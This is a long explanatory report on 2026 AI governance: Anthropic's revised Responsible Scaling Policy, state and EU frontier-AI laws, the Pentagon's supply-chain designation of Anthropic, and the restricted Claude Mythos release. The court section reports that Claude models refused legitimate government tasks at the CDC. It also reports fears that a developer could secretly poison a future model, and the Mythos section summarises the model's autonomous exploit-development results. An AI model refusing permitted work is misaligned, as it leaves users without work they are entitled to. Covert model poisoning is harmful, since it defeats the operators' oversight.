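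A critic can read this as a company changing a rule just before it would have had to break it. However, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day, although the old policy did not require one. It did some of the work voluntarily, but it no longer has a rule that would require that work next time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In a companion post, thezvi argues that many people had relied on the company's promises when making important decisions. GovAI agrees that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. It is less troubled by the loss because it had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the old footnote offered a way out.

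The footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic broke an absolute promise, but not the charge that it misled people. A condition in a footnote on page 13 does little to inform a reader who has seen the policy described as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Before the February 2026 change, Anthropic also had to invoke an exception, publicly acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation if it wanted to proceed without the required safeguards. Now it may proceed by default in a close race unless someone inside the company makes the case for stopping.

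GovAI nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably after studying it, because it prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But it worries that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. It also argues that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the company really believes only collective action can solve the problem.

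### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Two new documents partly replace the pledge. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to try not to lower one merely because it has failed to reach it. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had launched the research projects it promised on ambitious new security methods, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is far easier than securing a model against a foreign state, so this early success is weak evidence of how the company will handle harder goals.

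Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months. In them, it must assess the danger from all its public models, and from models used inside the company if these pose significantly greater risks, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to obtain regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that takes part in Anthropic's governance, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

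The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits so much that a safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic may also seek outside review voluntarily, and it was already running trials of such reviews in February.

These reports give outsiders more information than the old pledge did, but less assurance. Anthropic may say in them that it considers the risk unacceptable in absolute terms, an admission the old system discouraged. But the policy does not require the company to stop if it reaches that conclusion.

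Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company would strongly consider pausing even when none of the listed situations applies. Anthropic called this a clarification because the policy had never forbidden it to pause. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which makes the oversight somewhat more independent.

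Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, now treats the threshold for automated research as crossed only if overall AI progress speeds up dramatically. If progress would have fallen by half without AI tools, and the tools restore it to its earlier rate, they have doubled the speed of research but the threshold remains uncrossed. Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives less cause to expect a sudden acceleration. But the definition of a "highly capable" model, the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review all depend on this threshold, so narrowing it means they apply in fewer cases. The same version also requires that at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, see a completely unredacted Risk Report. The rest still receive a lightly redacted one.

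### How California enforces a framework the company writes

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

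The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked order. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses internally.

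The act does not set thresholds or define adequate safeguards. A company can meet the duty to publish with a modest framework, but breaking a specific promise in that framework violates state law. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

Developers also have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees working on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following its framework.

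Suppose a large developer has promised that outside experts will try to break a model's biological safeguards before every release. It wants to drop this promise for a launch next month. To do so lawfully, it would have to go through the following steps:

1. It checks where it made the promise. The duty to comply covers the framework it adopted under SB 53 and does not automatically extend to every safety policy on its website.
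2. It follows its own amendment procedure. The framework must explain how the company updates it, so ignoring a promised board vote, for instance, could itself be a violation.
3. It decides whether the change is "material". Dropping an outside test before release almost certainly is, but the act does not define the word.
4. It publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making the change. It needs no permission and does not have to announce the change in advance.
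5. It reports accurately on the release. The launch report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and the company may not make a materially false or misleading claim about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, the company can therefore retreat from its rule fairly easily if it does so openly. It can change the rule first, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards, provided it meets the 30-day deadline. "Our competitors do not do this" could be a sufficient justification if it is true. But the company cannot quietly skip the test while the old rule is in force, and trying to do so would be risky because the launch report would reveal that no outsider had tested the safeguards.

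Anthropic's February rewrite shows how little SB 53 restricts a developer that openly weakens its commitments. The company published the new text, a list of changes and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, well within the act's deadline for a statutory framework. Anthropic also says it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the abandoned pledge may never have been enforceable under the act.

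OpenAI has similarly divided its promises between its *Frontier Governance Framework* and the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it still uses for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The separation is practical because the laws use their own definitions and thresholds. It also protects the company, since breaking an ambitious promise in the statutory document could lead to a lawsuit, while breaking the same promise in the voluntary one mainly risks embarrassment. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises out of the statutory document.

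The act's ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary document, because it covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere. The attorney general could therefore sue over a false claim in a voluntary policy. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which protects a sincere plan that the company later changed.

An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Before 2026 OpenAI could have settled the meaning itself, but SB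 53 allows a court to do so, though only if the attorney general sues.

### New York, Illinois and the question of who checks

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after she and the legislature agreed to remove this ban and bring the text close to California's. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and examine their documents.

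Neither state requires regular independent audits of whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, met its deadlines and obtained the required approvals. Vaguer promises, such as keeping risk "acceptable", would be much harder to audit. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its RSP, but the policy limits the review to procedure, so it does not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were safe.

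Two California proposals from 2025 concern how AI developers are checked. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, with no penalty for staying out, and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The proposal gave the state no power to block a release. Developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier, so much would have depended on how strictly the state supervised these bodies.

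AB 1405 addressed the auditors' independence. Its 2025 text would have required AI auditors to register with the state, given the public a way to report their misconduct, and restricted them from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. Without some such rule, a compulsory audit may be little more than an opinion the developer has paid for. The bill imposed no safety duty on developers, however, and could not stop a model.

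### Europe adds fines and a power to withdraw models

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of its revenue or where it has its headquarters.

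Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties are general, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show its compliance by other means.

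The safety chapter requires signatories to write and follow a framework, much as SB 53 does. They must also define in advance which risks they consider acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if its risks meet that standard. They must send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model before releasing it, and any update to the framework within five business days. The AI Office therefore learns of a weakened promise sooner than California's public would, but signatories do not have to publish everything they send.

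Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% comes to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on releases and incidents | $1 million per violation | No approval needed, and no specific power to withdraw a model |
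| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The final version dropped the ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks |
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

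The European law goes beyond transparency most clearly by letting the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it finds a serious systemic risk, and fine the developer for refusing. Developers do not need a licence, however, and may release a model without waiting for approval. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fining powers are so recent that there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will act.

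European law has probably led OpenAI to restore a subject it had dropped from its voluntary promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, but OpenAI says its later governance framework covers "harmful manipulation". The European code lists manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, while California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

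China has regulated some AI products directly, without relying on a framework written by the company. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, bring in a human if a user threatened suicide, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. It would also have required a security assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled some humanlike custom agents in response to the final rules. The rules changed what users could do with a product much more directly than SB 53 does, but they address emotional dependence and child protection, and do not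 show how China would handle a model that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

### The federal attempt to stop the states

While the states were legislating, the Trump administration tried to stop them from regulating AI separately. The Senate had already rejected one such plan in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

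On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and make some federal broadband money conditional on states not having them. He asked two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to explore whether their existing powers could override state rules. His advisers were to draft a national law that would replace conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and the states' own purchasing of AI, but not for the safety of frontier models.

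An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or persuade Congress to override it. The conditions on funding can pressure a state, but developers still have to comply with state laws while the administration contests them. A developer that ignores SB 53 because of the order risks a penalty from California.

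Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later despite the order. She had obtained a much weaker version than the legislature had passed. The federal threat may have had little to do with that, since developers had also lobbied against the original bill. By October 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills, but Congress had not passed a law to replace the state frameworks. SB 53 remained in force, and New York's act was still due to take effect in January.

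## February–November 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the limits in its terms of use on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then excluded the company from military supply chains and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. By November, a federal court in California had struck down the exclusion under one statute, and an appeals court in Washington had upheld it under another.

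### Two limits on a military customer

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of the same size that summer.

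Anthropic wrote looser rules for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026, the Pentagon's rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two bans. It cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, so it relied on the department to keep to the contract. But Anthropic's training influences which requests a Claude model refuses, and this became important in court.

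The two bans restrict how customers may use a model and are separate from the capability thresholds in Anthropic's RSP, which concern what a model can do. None of the thresholds in version 3.0 covers surveillance or conventional weapons, so Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms without violating the RSP.

That version, which dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February, the same day the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum over the two bans. Anthropic risked its government business that week to keep the bans in its contract. The California court did not connect the new version to the ultimatum in its findings.

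### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Developers could refuse this contract condition, but they would lose the department's business.

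Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to legally buy commercial records about Americans without a warrant, and an AI system could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles of individuals. A promise to obey the law would not have met this objection, because Anthropic thought the law allowed too much.

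Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seemed inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential, although a government could consider a product valuable and its supplier unreliable.

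Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work such as their own accounting.

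Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons sent stop-work orders, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, had written the risk assessment the day before, calling Anthropic a hostile party and an "unacceptable national security threat". Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

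### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It named the same two uses as red lines and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But its contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", essentially the condition Anthropic had rejected.

The weapons clause barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. It therefore added little to rules the Pentagon already had to follow, some of which it writes itself. OpenAI maintained that the contract referred to the rules in force at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its policy. In early March, after public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially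 bought data. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further contract change before using OpenAI's services.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It planned to provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety checks and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won business Anthropic was losing.

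If OpenAI's controls work as it described them, it is better able to interrupt a military user than Anthropic, which can neither monitor nor shut down a model it has delivered. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI as a supplier, so technical risk alone is a weak explanation for excluding Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its public criticism explain the decision much better. Both courts later had to decide whether the refusal or the criticism had caused the exclusion.

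### One dispute under two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the statutes provide different routes for a challenge. The law firm Jones Walker explains that cases under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the older statute, the president's order and Hegseth's posts before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

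| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 legislation | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What Congress wanted to protect | National security systems | Covered technology products and the information on them |
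| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic on the same day, over the same dispute. The older statute required it to show that an enemy might subvert its systems, but under FASCSA it could argue that Anthropic's ordinary influence over its own product was enough.

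### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin concluded that Congress had aimed § 3252 at hidden sabotage, such as malicious code in a component. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly, and in Lin's view an IT supplier does not become an adversary by asking difficult questions or insisting on a clause.

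The government's technical case had also narrowed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a delivered model is static and that the company cannot alter it or turn it off. The Pentagon and cloud providers test every new model before using it. By the summer, the government was instead arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many IT suppliers could attempt this, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its questions and public criticism.

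The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found serious procedural faults too. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

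Hegseth's boycott was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin permanently blocked the boycott, the § 3252 designation and the agencies' implementation of the president's ban, but she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling protects Anthropic's right to compete for government work, but the Pentagon need not accept the company's terms and can choose another supplier through lawful procurement.

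### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

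Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority held that FASCSA does not require bad intent. It did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 or her view that Anthropic had no malicious motive, since neither mattered under the broader statute.

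Operational reliability was central to the court's reasoning. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. But Anthropic trains each model and could supply new versions, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered this influence sufficient.

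In *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the majority relied on past occasions when restrictions built into Claude stopped government users from completing tasks. It also relied on a past dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

Lin's findings make both incidents look less serious. The refusals in her case occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking with a software supplier had questioned a use of Claude. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. The incidents show that an AI model can refuse legitimate work and that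 contract terms can cause arguments, but they are weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in battle. The majority, however, required only a reasonable concern, and such a failure could kill soldiers.

The majority also accepted that no less drastic measure would be enough. According to a lawyers' note on Mondaq, the majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow FASCSA's advance-notice procedures as harmless because Anthropic promptly received the reasons and was able to respond afterwards, and its response did not change the Pentagon's decision.

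Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's summary of her opinion, she argued that FASCSA requires the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252, so the Pentagon had used FASCSA unlawfully. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The wording of FASCSA gives both sides some support. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it, which favours Henderson. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and people can manipulate a product without meaning harm. The majority's reading is linguistically plausible but has few obvious limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused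 to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider if it threatened to cut off a customer who had not paid.

### Did the government punish Anthropic for speaking?

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public statements and that the government had taken harmful action against the company. They disagreed about whether the statements had caused the action.

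Lin found that Anthropic's speech had been a substantial motive for the government's actions. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had condemned its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The bans came one day after Amodei's public refusal, although the government had given Anthropic clearances and praise during two years under the same usage limits. The government therefore had to prove that it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's speech, and Lin held that it had failed to do so.

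The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's support for AI regulation and the Pentagon's actions. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential. The chronology fits this account, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing contracts, and the relationship broke down when the negotiations reached their deadline.

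But the government's own argument in California weakens the majority's explanation. Its lawyers wrote there that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin reasoned that Anthropic would therefore have been excluded even if it had accepted the contract term. If so, its refusal alone cannot explain the exclusion, and the remaining explanation is the Pentagon's distrust, which officials had repeatedly tied to Anthropic's public statements. Lin's account of retaliation fits the known evidence better than the majority's, but it does not settle what FASCSA means, and a district court's findings do not bind the D.C. Circuit.

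### Who decides which operations go ahead

The government's best argument is that voters can hold a president responsible for a military decision, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but the public has no similar power over an AI company. This argument does not depend on sabotage or on Anthropic's motives. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to support the government in the D.C. Circuit, made this argument. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no harm.

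If ten suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would have to check a plan against ten private policies. Someone would also have to decide, perhaps during an operation, whether a search counted as "mass surveillance". Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Although offering exceptions is a concession, few commanders would want an operation to depend on that call.

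Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. A supplier that declines a sale has no veto if its customer has alternatives, and Hegseth said he had many. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer made the same point, saying the government could stop buying Claude without damaging Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic also knew Claude's failures better than the Pentagon did, and refusing to sell a product for a task at which it may fail is ordinary engineering caution. This second defence fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where the objection was mainly about civil liberties.

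The principle that no supplier may decide which lawful operations go ahead is a good reason for the Pentagon to end its own contract. It justifies keeping Claude out of other contractors' military work only if the Pentagon cannot control that risk through ordinary procurement rules. In California, the government made this argument about subcontractors, but Lin noted that Michael's assessment had not mentioned it and that ordinary rules already appeared to cover the risk. The principle does not justify banning Claude at the housing finance regulator or forbidding private companies to trade with Anthropic. An early analysis in Lawfare made a similar distinction, accepting that Claude raised "vendor reliability issues" but finding serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth had done.

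### What changed for Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic kept both bans. The dispute changed who could buy Claude and on what terms more than it changed the model. Before Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

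Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government pointed to news of the company's growth between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then. Neither side's figures isolate the effect of the FASCSA designation, which the injunction did not cover.

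The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. By April, White House officials were discussing possible uses of its new Mythos model, and the NSA and NASA were reportedly beginning to deploy it. Lin treated these contacts as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority was not persuaded and described the continued work as limited.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under FASCSA, while Lin's injunction continued to block the wider bans. According to the note on Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only after a contracting officer applies the exclusion to its contract, and even then the ban covers only work on that contract. A company might have to stop using Claude to write software for the Pentagon but could still use it for unrelated commercial work. Steptoe reported on 19 October that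 the department had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, although it had already told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products.

The designation formally covers only certain contracts, but many contractors may stop using Claude for other work too, because keeping military and civilian work separate costs money and a false certificate can lead to liability. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

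The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect safeguards unrelated to military ethics. According to the legal analysis on Mondaq, ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as "manipulation" if they risk denying the government a function it needs. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, may protect the public but also stop a government scientist from getting answers. Developers can reduce this conflict by giving vetted agencies a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But the ruling gives Pentagon suppliers a reason to weaken any safeguard that might inconvenience the department, even one that their own safety frameworks require.

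On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this one more promising than most because of the dissent, the novelty of the questions and the conflict with the California ruling. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can continue to treat a developer's restrictions on its own model as a supply chain risk.

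## April–June 2026: Claude Mythos and the executive order on early government access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was unusually good at breaking into software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important systems. Neither any government nor Anthropic's own safety framework required the restriction. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to release such models in stages, starting with the government.

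### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Earlier Claude models could find software flaws but rarely turned them into working attacks. In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos, describes a more formal version of this test. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and told it to build an attack that could run its own code and copy a secret file. Mythos made five attempts from each group, 250 in all, and succeeded far more reliably than Opus 4.6.

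Almost all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos still beat the older models when Anthropic removed them from the test. But the test environment lacked the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, which a real attacker would also have to defeat.

Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software. In each of ten trials, Mythos solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used from another benchmark, Cybench, which can therefore no longer measure improvement. Mythos could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and this finding mattered most for the release.

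Defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because the surest way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it. Anthropic therefore vetted its partners instead of blocking their cyber requests. It used classifiers to monitor three kinds of activity: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, risky dual uses such as developing exploits, and common dual uses such as looking for flaws. For a future general release, it planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

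### What Anthropic's framework required

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's RSP had taken effect five days before the announcement, and none of its four capability thresholds concerned cyberattacks. The company wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos "does not stem from" the policy's requirements.

| Decision about Mythos | Did the RSP require it? |
|---|---|
| Filters against help with known chemical and biological weapons | Yes, at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 protections |
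| A published account of how the model changes the latest Risk Report | Yes, once Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model |
| A 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wide use inside the company | No; Anthropic did this for the first time |
| No general release | No |
| Use only for cybersecurity | No |

Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk, as the RSP defines it, remained low. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos to everyone. It considered the risk of harmful action by the model itself "very low, but higher than for previous models".

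The most difficult judgement was whether Mythos had crossed the RSP threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison started. The company attributed the gains to human researchers, whom it interviewed, and concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model, and acknowledged that it could not publish its most direct evidence.

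Some readers took the footnote as proof that the RSP had failed to control the release. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* read it more mildly, saying that Mythos was dangerous in one specific way and the policy was about other dangers. The two readings are compatible, since Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to keep its best model off the market but had no rule about it in its main safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does have cyber thresholds, and a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in major operating systems without help would at least have been a candidate for the Critical level.

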